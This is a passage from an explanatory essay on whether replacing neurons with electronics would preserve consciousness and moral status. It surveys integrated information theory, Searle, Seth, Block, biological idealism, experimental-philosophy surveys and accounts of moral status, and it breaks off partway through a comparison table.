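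Neither theory by itself implies that silicon could support consciousness. That conclusion also requires computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Someone could accept that broadcasting is necessary for experience and still hold that living neurons have to do it. As Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, an influential review of the prospects for conscious AI by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues covers only theories that fit computational functionalism, and its conclusions depend on that assumption.

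### What Φ measures

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, requires a conscious system to have a certain kind of physical structure. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features of experience they consider self-evident: it exists for the person who has it, and it is structured, specific, unified, and has definite borders. They infer that a conscious system as a whole must affect its own past and future possibilities in a way that its separate parts do not. Φ (phi) measures how much it does so.

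Two switches can illustrate the idea. Each is on or off and updates once a second. In one device, each switch copies the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. The present state identifies one of four possible past states, which is 2 bits of information. If the device is cut between the switches, and each receives random signals instead of the other's state, neither switch's state carries any information about its own past. All 2 bits therefore belong to the whole. In another device, each switch copies its own previous state. The whole again holds 2 bits, but each switch holds 1 bit by itself, so the cut loses nothing and the integrated information is zero.

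In an early version of the theory, the measure was roughly

$$\varphi = \min_{\text{cuts}}\; D\Big(p(\text{past}\mid\text{present})\;\Big\|\;\prod_k p(\text{past}_k\mid\text{present}_k)\Big)$$

where *k* runs over the parts that the cut leaves and *D* is a standard distance between probability distributions, in bits. As Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain, the calculation uses the cut that loses the least information. Otherwise two unconnected devices could pass for one unified system if someone happened to cut through the middle of one of them. Later versions also count effects on the future and examine every combination of parts, and Φ sums up the resulting structure.

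In IIT, a complex is the set of parts with the highest value, and only a complex is conscious. Two people in conversation influence each other far less than the neurons inside each head do, so there are two minds and no third one made of both.

Tononi and Koch cite the cerebellum as evidence for IIT, because it has many neurons but contributes little or nothing to consciousness. This fits a theory on which the number of cells matters less than how they interact. They add that when consciousness fades in deep sleep, some kinds of anaesthesia and generalised seizures, interactions between areas of cortex become weaker and more uniform. These facts give little reason to prefer IIT to its rivals, because a workspace theorist can say that the cerebellum takes no part in the broadcast and that deep sleep interrupts the broadcast.

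### Chips and software

Two systems can function identically but differ in Φ, a measure of integrated information. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small networks that respond identically to every input and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Φ is 21.01 for one network and 3.64 for another. The third has no feedback, so according to IIT it cannot be conscious.

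This is consistent with Chalmers's argument, because the networks' parts depend on one another in different ways, so the networks are not functional isomorphs in his sense. If a surgeon instead replaced each neuron with a physical chip that followed the same rule and acted directly on the same neighbours, every probability in the calculation would stay the same, and so would Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of IIT, accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

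In IIT, the highest value of Φ also determines the scale of description. Tononi and Koch think the relevant scale in a human brain is probably whole neurons over about a tenth of a second. A chip contains many transistors that switch far faster than that. If the transistors formed complexes with a higher Φ than the network of chips, the network would not count as conscious, even though it copied the brain's network exactly.

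Software raises a bigger problem because simulated neurons don't physically act on each other. When a computer simulates two neurons that excite each other, they are patterns in memory that a processor reads and rewrites. Chandaria and colleagues (2026) write in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that IIT describes "what the physical system can do to itself". Tononi and Koch compare simulating a brain to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space around the computer. The computer itself has a Φ, but each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others. Tononi and Koch therefore suspect that the machine breaks up into many tiny complexes, each with a Φ close to zero, whatever program it is running.

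This remains a suspicion because nobody can calculate Φ for a real computer. The best support comes from *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which describes a system of four logic gates and a simple 117-gate computer that simulates it. The four gates form a single complex, while the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. Some small groups of the computer's gates do form complexes, but their structure is unrelated to the four-gate system.

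Researchers have connected artificial neurons of both types to the lobster's stomach circuit. The French team's neuron was a program, while the San Diego team's was an analog circuit in which the voltages for *x*, *y* and *z* physically drive one another. IIT requires physical loops of this kind, so the analog circuit as a whole might have a small Φ and the program next to none, although both can send much the same current into a living cell. Nobody has calculated these values, which would be difficult because the theory's mathematics applies to parts with a few distinct states, not to continuous voltages.

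A small Φ would give the circuit only minimal experience. Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience, and they compare that trace to the heat left in matter one degree above absolute zero. Many readers take this as a reason to reject the theory.

According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), IIT also counts inactive elements, because a neuron that could have fired but did not is part of the system's causal structure. If a surgeon replaced a neuron with an inert plug during a second when the neuron would have been silent anyway, no other cell would behave differently, but the patient's experience could change. IIT and Chalmers agree that the brain that merely replays a recording has no experience. On IIT, this is because its parts do not affect one another.

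### Shanahan's objection

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan 2015) adapts gradual replacement to challenge what integrated information theory (IIT) implies about software. Tiny devices gradually replace a person's neurons. Each device sends the neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, the computer also simulates the connection between them, so the brain progressively loses its physical feedback loops. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, but according to IIT, hardly any experience is left at the end.

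Tononi and Koch's theory allows sudden changes in consciousness as well as the gradual fading that Shanahan thinks they are committed to. They predict that if someone slowly cooled the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, consciousness would split in two at a critical point, because each hemisphere would then have a higher Φ than the whole brain. During Shanahan's procedure, the borders of the complex, the set of neurons with the highest Φ, might likewise jump inwards. Chalmers objects to sudden disappearances because known laws are smooth, but here the connections could weaken smoothly while the complex changed abruptly.

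The patient in the story is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. His simulated successor, Twin Tononi, goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. When somebody shows him a scan, he can dispute it, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection, because Tononi and Koch describe their own consciousness as the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and the twin would be just as certain for functionally equivalent reasons.

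Shanahan then imagines torturing the twin and afterwards restoring the living brain. IIT implies that nobody was in pain, although Tononi would remember agony. Shanahan then offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before he returns, and doubts that even the most committed believer in IIT would accept, however poor. Shanahan is probably right, but this is weak evidence against IIT, because a person who was 95 per cent sure of the theory would still face a 5 per cent chance of real torture and could sensibly refuse.

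The more serious part of the objection concerns self-knowledge. People do not say they are conscious because they have measured the Φ of their brains. If Tononi's Φ fell to zero while his neurons' functions stayed the same, he would still say the same things. Shanahan concludes that, on IIT, it is hard to see why Tononi has any better reason than his twin to claim he is conscious, yet the theory starts from that claim.

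IIT's defenders answer arguments of this type by distinguishing what a system does from what it is. *What we are is more than what we do* argues that no functional test can show whether a system is conscious, because systems can do the same things and differ in what they are. *Only what exists can cause* also denies that the simulated and the living brain produce their words in the same way. On its account, a single conscious entity causes the living brain's words, whereas the computer is "just an aggregate of 'dust'" and as a whole causes nothing. This gives Tononi's experience a role in his speech that no experience has in his twin's. But the answer depends on IIT's own account of causes, and Shanahan can reply that the words would be the same either way.

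*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses a related criticism, the substitution argument. If engineers could change a system's mechanisms so that IIT's prediction about its experience changed while its reports stayed the same, then reports and predictions would conflict, and it would be unclear how an experiment could support the theory. The best reply draws on Tononi and Koch's method, which is to test IIT first on healthy people, whose reports everyone trusts, and only then extend it to machines, just as physicists inferred black holes from a theory that had worked elsewhere. This is reasonable, but the evidence from healthy people cannot separate IIT from a functionalist theory that makes the same predictions about them, because in those people the structure and the function always occur together.

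Moon and Pae add that if an unconscious system could do everything we do, it is a mystery why consciousness evolved. Tononi and Koch reply that integration is useful even if it is not necessary, because a network without feedback usually needs many more parts to do the same job. In simulations where simple vehicles evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes, the better-adapted vehicles had more integrated control networks. That would explain why evolution favoured brains with a high Φ, although experience itself would still have no separate function.

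### Searle, and the furnace that heats nothing

Searle's argument about causal powers starts with a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols to produce answers that read like a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also only follows rules about symbols, so Searle argues that brains have causal powers that no program supplies.

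A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still understand nothing. His critics think a system inside the man's head could understand things that the man does not. Even if Searle is right about this, his argument is about programs, not electronics that physically replace neurons. He allowed that other materials might have the brain's powers and thought that only research could show which. Since he never identified those powers, his view doesn't let us make a definite prediction about a patient who has had half their neurons replaced with silicon.

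In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) suggests that feeling may be a physical property that a program can describe but not produce, just as a simulated furnace cannot heat a real house. A simulated heart cannot pump blood either, though an artificial one can. The property need not be biological, so a machine of the right physical kind might have it. Harnad thinks people overlook the possibility that a simulation lacks feeling because anyone can check whether a house is warm, but only the one who feels can tell whether there is any feeling.

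Harnad also rejects Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. Chalmers stipulates that the person's behaviour cannot change, so we cannot tell from her failure to report a loss of feeling whether she has lost any.

Chalmers agrees that flying and digestion need more than the right organization, but he holds that minds are different. Simulating some things does reproduce them, as when a simulated calculator really adds. Harnad has shown that feeling might be like heat, but Chalmers can reply that it might be like addition. Electronics that replace neurons are also more like an artificial heart than a simulated one. The San Diego circuit, for example, passed real current into living cells and restored a real rhythm. The stomach circuit offers no evidence on whether brains need anything more than the signals to be real.

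### Seth on staying alive

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not think life has to be based on carbon. He argues in part that brains may do things that are not computations in the standard sense. In a standard computation, only the order of the steps matters, whereas a neuron's effects may depend on exact timing, on electric fields that spread through the tissue and on chemicals that drift between cells. A digital computer can approximate these processes, as it can approximate digestion, without carrying them out.

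Seth's positive case starts from the brain's constant prediction and regulation of bodily conditions such as heartbeat, temperature and energy supply. In a passage quoted in the essay *only what is alive can be conscious*, he writes that emotions, moods and even the basic feeling of being alive map neatly onto these predictions. He adds that the processes behind them are deeply, and perhaps inextricably, rooted in our nature as living things that keep regenerating themselves. Computer hardware does not have to keep rebuilding itself to continue existing. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

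If he is right, a chip that copied a cortical neuron's signals would still lack something, because it would not keep itself alive. One such chip would hardly matter in a brain that was otherwise alive, but a brain made entirely of them would probably have no experiences unless its parts maintained and regenerated themselves as cells do.

A functionalist can accept that feeling is linked to the body without concluding that it requires a living brain. Much of what we feel is about staying alive, but a system can represent something without sharing its nature, as a heart monitor tracks a pulse without having one. A silicon brain that regulated a living body in the same way would make the same predictions about that body. Seth's points about timing, fields and chemistry still support the testable view Klatzmann and Doerig describe, that electronics cannot match the processing in living tissue.

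### Block on roles and realizers

Ned Block, who disputed Chalmers's use of the word "pathology", has a different objection to functionalism. In his article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck, and in a wine glass the arrangement of the molecules realizes it.

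Computational functionalists assume that the role a state plays is enough for consciousness. Block thinks they assume this too hastily, because the physical thing that fills the role may matter as well. According to *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine*, he suggests that the electrochemical processing in neurons may matter, which lies below the level at which we describe the brain as computing. If it does, a chip could do every computation that a neuron does and still lack what experience depends on.

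The view that electrochemistry matters is supported mainly by the lack of evidence that computation alone is enough. Every creature that people confidently call conscious has both the computations and the electrochemistry, so no observation has shown which of them matters, or whether both do. But these creatures also share DNA and a need for water, and few people think experience depends directly on those, so Block needs a reason to single out electrochemistry. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument also applies to a change in the physical mechanism that carries out the computations, but it has little force for Block, who doubts that introspection would be reliable in such a case.

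Block's view does not support the argument from cheap parts. Lobster neurons are electrochemical and the San Diego circuit is not, so on his view the circuit may have taken over a neuron's role without having what matters to experience.

IIT and the biological views differ about which electronic brains could be conscious, but their leading defenders agree that present AI is not conscious. In 2026 Seth, Block and Tononi published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*.

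### If consciousness comes first

All these theories are about what a physical system needs to be conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, instead treat experience as fundamental and matter as how it appears from outside, a view they call biological idealism. They compare reality to an ocean and an individual subject to a whirlpool in it. A whirlpool lasts only while it keeps itself going, and they argue that a subject must likewise keep producing its own parts and boundary, as living things do. On this view, a living brain is how a subject appears to others and does not generate experience.

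They apply this to gradual replacement. They argue that a chip can copy a neuron's function but is not part of the living process that makes someone a separate subject, so each replacement removes part of that subject. They predict growing depersonalisation, in which the patient feels detached from herself. Her thoughts would seem increasingly mechanical or foreign until her experience stopped, leaving "only a speaking automaton". They conclude that an AI which begs for its life has no experiences and that it is permissible to switch it off. They accept that a silicon system could be a subject if it really produced and maintained itself, but they would call it a new form of life.

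Bekkers and Ciaunica cite artificial limbs as partial evidence for their view. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and one user described wearing a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Surgery that connects a prosthesis to living nerves and muscle makes its use more natural. But a functionalist would also expect these results, because an ordinary prosthesis sends the brain almost none of the signals an arm would, and the surgery restores some of them. Cochlear implants are also evidence against their view, because many users find that voices sound more natural after months with the device.

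They say their view could turn out to be false, and that a patient who behaved as before and reported no change after complete replacement would count against it. However, they assume that the chips preserve behaviour, including what the patient says. The test therefore has the same weakness as Schneider's chip test and cannot distinguish their view from functionalism.

### Four cases compared

The table assumes that each device does its job well, and that replacements in the cortex and of the whole brain do it exactly. Theorists mostly discuss replacing a whole brain, so many of the other entries are inferences from their views. The theories disagree mainly about the cortex and the whole brain. None of them gives a reason to think that a lobster's brain has less experience because electronics replaced a neuron in its stomach circuit, or that a person with a cochlear implant is less conscious.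 On IIT, however, the stomach circuit might be a tiny complex of its own, separate from the brain, and a new part could slightly change the circuit's Φ.

| Theory | One stomach neuron | Cochlear implant | Half of the cortex | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace and higher-order theories, with functionalism | No effect on any experience the lobster has | User is conscious and hears | Experience stays the same | Conscious |
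| IIT, with chips that act on one another as neurons do | No effect on the brain's experience | User is conscious and hears | Experience probably stays the same | Probably conscious |
| IIT, with software on an ordinary computer | No effect on the brain's experience | User is conscious and hears | Experience shrinks, perhaps in jumps | Next to no experience |
| Searle's causal powers | No effect | User is conscious and hears | Depends on whether the chips have the brain's powers | Same condition; running a program is not enough |
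| Seth's biological naturalism | No effect | User is conscious and hears | Uncertain, since much of the brain is still alive | Probably not conscious, unless the parts are alive |
| Block, if electrochemistry matters | No effect | User is conscious and hears | Some experience may be missing | Probably not conscious |
| Biological idealism | No effect on the brain's experience | User is conscious, but the device may feel foreign | Experience fades and the person feels unreal | Not conscious |

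## What surveys find about replaced brains

Theories of consciousness disagree most about people whose cortex or whole brain is electronic, and nobody can yet examine such a person. Researchers have instead described imaginary beings to the public, and sometimes to philosophers, and asked for their views. The answers can show which features lead people to believe a being has feelings, and how far experts disagree. They are poor evidence of whether the being would have feelings, because participants know only what the researcher has told them about it.

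### Four versions of David

The philosopher Bryce Huebner published the experiments closest to the question in 2010. Each participant read about one of four versions of a being called David, who had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer's central processing unit (CPU). They then rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that David had a certain belief and a certain feeling. In the first experiment, with 95 participants, the belief was that 2 + 2 = 4 and the feeling was pain. In the second, with 109 participants, the feeling was happiness. Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* quotes the statements from one of the studies, "It believes that triangles have three sides" and "It feels happy when it gets what it wants", and says that the robot acted exactly like a human.

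In every group of the first experiment, most people agreed that David believed that 2 + 2 = 4, and the groups did not differ significantly. They did differ about pain:

| David's body and brain | Agreed that he feels pain |
|---|---|
| Human body, human brain | 18 of 22 |
| Human body, CPU | 11 of 25 |
| Robot body, human brain | 9 of 23 |
| Robot body, CPU | 5 or 6 of 25 |

Huebner published the full counts only for the two mixed beings. The other two rows are reconstructed from his chi-squared statistics, which measure how unevenly the answers were split among "agree", "neither" and "disagree". The only counts that fit are 18, 4 and 0, in some order, for the fully human David, and 14, 6 and 5 for the fully artificial one. The 18 people almost certainly agreed, and the 14 almost certainly disagreed.

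When David had a human body, replacing his brain with a CPU reduced agreement that he felt pain from 82 to 44 per cent. It significantly lowered the average ratings for both pain (p = 0.014) and happiness (p = 0.041). When David had a robot body, the material of his brain made no significant difference to either rating, but the groups were small enough that the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a group of 25 people, a result of 44 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 27 and 63 per cent.

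Huebner concludes that people judge whether a system has beliefs by what it does, whatever it is made of, but require more before attributing feelings to it. His data suggest this but don't establish it, because the effects of David's make-up on attributions of feelings and of beliefs did not differ significantly when compared directly in either experiment (p = 0.130 for pain and 0.159 for happiness).

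The result for the human body with a CPU is awkward for anyone who finds the argument from cheap parts obvious. This David has electronics in place of his entire brain, far more than one stomach neuron, yet only 8 of the 25 participants denied that he felt pain. Another 6 neither agreed nor disagreed. Huebner points out that an average rating near the middle of the scale would have hidden this split, because it could also mean that everyone was undecided.

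People are more sceptical when the whole being is artificial. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, asked about silicon and steel robots disposed to behave outwardly just as certain familiar living beings do. Participants largely denied that such robots would have those beings' sensations. This agrees with the last row of the table, but it does not contradict Chalmers, even as a record of what people find plausible, because robots that only behave like living beings need not be functional isomorphs of them.

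### Bodies and wording

In 2008, the philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote in Scientific American that people were more willing to ascribe feelings to a being with a human-looking body, whether it had a brain or a CPU. The figures Huebner later published support this only in part. A robot body significantly lowered pain ratings when David had a human brain (p = 0.027), but had no significant effect on them when he had a CPU. It did not significantly affect happiness ratings in either case.

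Pain and happiness may differ here because many people think of pain as something in the body. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter describes a study in which participants read about badly injured soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. Seventy per cent chose the answer that such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, whereas most philosophers would say that he has no pain until he feels it. Someone who thinks of pain as a condition of an injured leg could doubt that a metal leg can have it, even when the leg belongs to a being with a living brain. Happiness has no such location, so the same doubt would not apply to it. This explanation is a guess, since Huebner did not ask his participants where they thought pain was.

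Appearance might also affect judgments more directly. The philosophers Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols propose that cues such as a face or responsive movement quickly and automatically incline people to ascribe mental states of all kinds, though slower reflection can override that inclination. They note that "robots cannot feel pain or emotion" is practically a platitude, so participants with time to think may simply repeat it. In related research, people who denied that a simple robot could feel pain tended to explain that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. They named the feature whose importance philosophers dispute, but gave no reason to think it matters.

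Wording matters at least as much. Reuter argues that mostly specialists use "consciousness" to mean having experiences, so researchers have to ask about particular states such as pain. Small changes in the question can then alter the answer. In one study he reviews, participants rated how natural sentences about a company sounded, from 1 to 7. "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored 2.8. But other researchers found no significant difference between calling Microsoft "depressed" and saying that it was "feeling depressed", so the word "feel" does not always have this effect.

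The best-documented example involves Jimmy, an imaginary robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms, who picks out a box of the right colour and moves it. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people without philosophical training tended to agree that Jimmy saw red (an average of 5.15 out of 7) but not that he felt pain (2.54). Philosophers mostly denied both. Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that the non-philosophers agreed that Jimmy saw red because they had no other way to report that he had processed information about colour. They let people choose from several descriptions, including "detected green" and "identified the green box", and only 7 of 25 participants chose "Jimmy saw green".

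In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma noticed an odd result in the comparison group, who read about a normal student called Timmy doing the same task. Only 57 per cent agreed that Timmy "saw green", and only half that he "detected green", though he had plainly done both. Sytsma suspected that the list of options was putting people off. When he repeated the study with blue as the target colour, 42 per cent agreed that Jimmy "saw blue", up from 28 per cent for green in the original study, but the groups were small and the rise could easily be chance. He then changed the first two options to "detected the blue box" and "saw the blue box", to match the others. Slightly more than half now agreed that Jimmy saw the box, significantly more than in the original study.

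Jimmy was equally capable in all three studies, yet the share of people who said that he saw something ranged from 28 per cent to just over half. The studies worded the options differently, and Sytsma also used another target colour and a revised story. When answers vary this much, a single percentage from a survey about electronic brains deserves little weight. Comparisons within one experiment, such as Huebner's between a brain and a CPU, are more reliable because everyone answers the same question, though a label such as "CPU" may bring its own associations. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, raise a similar worry about philosophers' thought experiments on "zombies", imaginary beings physically like us but without experiences. The word may lead readers to draw conclusions based on the zombies in horror films.

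### Philosophers on uploading and other minds

Professional philosophers do not agree about such cases either. PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical work, surveyed them in October and November 2020. One question, as printed in full in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,016 who answered, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, 27 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 19 per cent gave some other answer.

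The 54 per cent of these philosophers who regard uploading as death do not necessarily think that a digital brain has no experiences. Some may think, as Gubrud does, that the person dies and leaves a copy, and still expect the copy to be conscious. The same survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter. For this case, 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival, though the rebuilt traveller has an ordinary living brain. Many philosophers evidently think that a person does not survive being copied, whatever the copy is made of, and this may explain many of the death answers about uploading.

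The PhilPapers survey had no questions about partial replacement, such as a person with a silicon hippocampus or half a silicon cortex. It also did not cover whether replacing neurons one at a time would be better than replacing them all at once. Chalmers and Mogensen disagree about these cases, so the survey does not show which of them has more support.

A separate question asked for which groups some members are conscious, and 1,092 philosophers answered it. They judged each group separately:

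| Group | Conscious (per cent) | Not conscious (per cent) | No clear verdict (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 65.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Flies | 34.5 | 38.4 | 27.1 |
| Worms | 24.2 | 46.6 | 29.2 |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3.4 | 82.4 | 14.2 |
| Future AI systems | 39.2 | 26.8 | 34.0 |

The list did not include lobsters. Their closest relatives on it were flies, and philosophers split almost evenly on whether flies are conscious. The survey took place a year before Birch and colleagues published their review of the evidence on decapods. More respondents accepted consciousness in future AI systems than in flies. But respondents only had to judge whether *some* members of each group are conscious, so they could accept consciousness in one exotic future machine and reject it in nearly all others. An emulated brain might be one of the machines they accepted, but the question did not mention emulated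 brains.

These answers fit the wider disagreement about theory. Functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness in the survey, but only 33 per cent of the 1,020 who answered that question accepted or leaned towards it. Another 22 per cent favoured dualism, the view that experience is something beyond the physical, and 13 per cent favoured the identity theory, the view that mental states are states of the brain. On Searle's Chinese room, 67 per cent said it does not understand and 18 per cent said it does. Someone can agree with Searle about the room and still accept, as he did, that machines might think.

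The figures describe a self-selected group. PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 23 per cent completed the survey. The questions about uploading and other minds were among 60 additional ones, of which each respondent had to answer only ten, so many of those who answered them had chosen to do more than required. Most were not specialists in the philosophy of mind. The results are good evidence that there is no consensus about electronic brains, since only a very strange bias could produce this much disagreement among people who really agreed, but they are much weaker evidence about which view is correct.

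Neuroscientists know more about what an emulation would have to copy. In a survey described in Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, their median estimate of when it might be possible to emulate a human brain was 2125. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept this engineering forecast and still deny that an emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious.

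### Moral judgments about artificial people

People's beliefs about a being's feelings appear to influence how much they would mind harming it. In a 2007 study that Reuter reviews, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had more than 1,200 people compare pairs of characters, such as a frog and a fetus, on various mental capacities and say which character it would be more painful for them to harm. The capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience (including hunger, fear and pain) and agency (including memory and planning). Reluctance to harm a character correlated closely with its ratings for experience (r = 0.85, or about 72 per cent of the variation) and only weakly with its ratings for agency (r = 0.26, or about 7 per cent).

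If the same pattern holds for replaced brains, the participants in Huebner's study who doubted that David felt pain once he had a CPU would presumably also have worried less about hurting him. They were still just as ready to say that he knew some arithmetic.

Huebner tested moral judgments more directly in unpublished work with the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Participants read about a scientist who switches off an android and erases his program without asking permission. The android looks and behaves like an ordinary human. One group read that he can feel pain, and the other that he has hopes, fears and other emotions. Participants rated the scientist's act from 1, completely permissible, to 7, morally forbidden. The average was 3.10 in the first group and 3.21 in the second, so both leaned slightly towards calling the act permissible.

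That is a surprisingly mild judgment of destroying a being that hopes and fears. Perhaps the participants did not fully believe the description and still thought of the android as a machine that only behaves as if it had feelings. Or they may have accepted that he had feelings but thought that painlessly switching him off did him little harm. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also did not include an android without feelings for comparison, so it does not show how much difference the feelings made.

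Laakasuo (2023) surveyed 1,007 people about whether they morally approved of uploading, meaning technology that would copy or transfer a person's brain into digital form. Approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also had a strong sense that their own existence mattered. The study measured beliefs and attitudes at one time, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused the disapproval. Disapproval of uploading also does not imply that an uploaded person would lack moral status. Someone can think it wrong to clone human beings and still believe that a cloned child would have the same rights as any other.

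## Where accounts of moral status draw the line

Whether others would owe an uploaded person the same treatment as before depends on what gives anyone moral status, and philosophers disagree about that. Many recognise a highest level, full moral status, which ordinary human adults have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this mainly involves a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to benefit others. Some add strong reasons to help the being and treat it fairly. These reasons apply to every moral agent, whether or not the agent knows the being or belongs to its species.

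### Sentience

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration. If lobsters feel pain, their pain counts as much as human pain of the same intensity and duration. On this account, sentience gives a creature moral status, because one that feels nothing has no interests to consider. Killing a lobster need not be as bad as killing a woman with plans and friends, because she has far more to lose. *Moral Status* also counts comparable interests equally, but adds that persons have rights against being sacrificed for a greater total benefit, and that sentient creatures without self-awareness lack these rights.

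If moral status depends on the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience, replacing neurons with electronics would remove it only by ending all such experience. Replacing half the cortex probably wouldn't do that, even if the electronic half produced no experience, since people with a single hemisphere can still suffer and feel pleasure. Replacing the whole brain might, depending on which theory of consciousness is correct.

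A faulty device could also produce a patient who sees, hears and reasons but is never pleased or troubled by anything. *Moral Status* implies that she would have no moral status. On its view, she would not even have desires, since a desire involves a tendency to feel satisfied or frustrated. Anyone who still thinks it would be wrong to kill her needs some other basis for moral status.

### The capacities of a person

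One candidate is personhood, which later philosophers have defined in more detail than Locke did. Mary Anne Warren, in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973), listed consciousness (especially the capacity to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. She thought a person might lack some of these, but a being with none of them was not a person. Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), proposed six conditions: a person is rational, has states such as beliefs, is treated as a person by others, can treat them the same way in return, uses language, and is conscious of herself in a special way.

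Neither Warren's nor Dennett's list of conditions for personhood mentions living tissue. Locke even held that a person could continue in a different thinking substance if the same consciousness continued. But the two lists have different implications for a fully electronic brain. Warren's first condition requires experience, so whether the device qualifies on her view depends partly on whether it has any. Dennett held that a being has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs. He did not think experience was something extra that could be missing when all the functions were present, so on his view a substitute that performed all the same functions would preserve personhood.

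A faulty device could take away a patient's personhood but leave her sentient. If it left her unable to remember her past or plan for the future, she would lose the life story that *Moral Status* requires of a person. She would still have rights if she kept some awareness of herself over time, but they would be easier to override. Newborns are a familiar problem for these accounts. If only persons have full status, newborns lack it and, according to the encyclopedia, might rank with dogs and rabbits.

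### Rational agency

Kant held that a being has dignity because of its autonomy, the capacity to set its own ends by practical reasoning. He attributed dignity to all rational beings, not only humans, so what a being is made of has no direct importance. A lobster lacks autonomy with or without an electronic neuron. Kant still opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it could lead people to mistreat one another.

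Kant would not accept that a being lacks dignity because its parts obey physical laws, since he thought that human actions, as events in nature, also have causes. For him, a replacement would matter if it changed who was in control. A patient with a chip that made her adopt whatever goal its manufacturer transmitted might feel everything she felt before and still lose her autonomy. An exact substitute for her whole brain would preserve her reasoning if reasoning is a matter of function. A Kantian could object that choosing a goal requires a point of view, and her moral status would then again depend on a theory of consciousness.

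### Species

Some philosophers hold that belonging to the human species is enough for full status. This view covers newborns and people with severe cognitive impairments, whom the previous two accounts tend to leave out. To avoid excluding intelligent aliens, its defenders can say that a being has full status if it is human or has sophisticated capacities.

If being human is enough for full moral status, the material of the body outside the brain matters. Species membership depends on such things as parentage and DNA, and a woman with an electronic brain still has human parents and human DNA in the rest of her body. As long as that body is alive, she is arguably a living human organism, with full status even if she feels nothing. An identical device in a robot would have to qualify for moral status by its own capacities. A critic can fairly ask why a living human body should make that difference.

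The encyclopedia makes the same point with the philosopher Jeff McMahan's thought experiment about "Superchimps", chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence. If a chimpanzee's status depended on what was normal for its species, an ordinary chimpanzee would gain status once Superchimps outnumbered the rest, even though nothing about it had changed.

### Social relations

Other accounts give weight to relationships. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full status. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) summarises Warren's later, mixed view that certain psychological capacities are enough for status by themselves, and that a being with lesser capacities can gain status through its relationships, as babies and pets do.

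A lobster kept as a pet might therefore have a higher status than one in the sea, regardless of any electronics in its stomach. Electronics could lower a person's status only if that status depended partly on her relationships and people ended them. On a purely relational account, a family that disowned a woman after learning about her new brain would lower her status just when she most needed protection. Warren's mixed view avoids this if the woman's own capacities are sufficient. The encyclopedia's main objection to relational accounts is that relationships give reasons only to the people in them. A Martian with no ties to human beings would have no relational reason to spare a human baby, but the baby's moral status should give everyone a reason to spare it.

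The table shows how the accounts apply to four cases, on the assumption that the devices in the brain are exact substitutes and the rest of the body is alive.

| What gives status | Lobster with an electronic stomach neuron | Person with a cochlear implant | Person with half the cortex replaced | Person with the whole brain replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Has status if lobsters can feel | Has status | Very probably has status | Has status if the device can feel |
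| Personhood that requires experience (Locke, Warren in 1973) | Not a person | Person | Very probably a person | Person if the device has experiences |
| Personhood by function (Dennett) | Not a person | Person | Person | Person |
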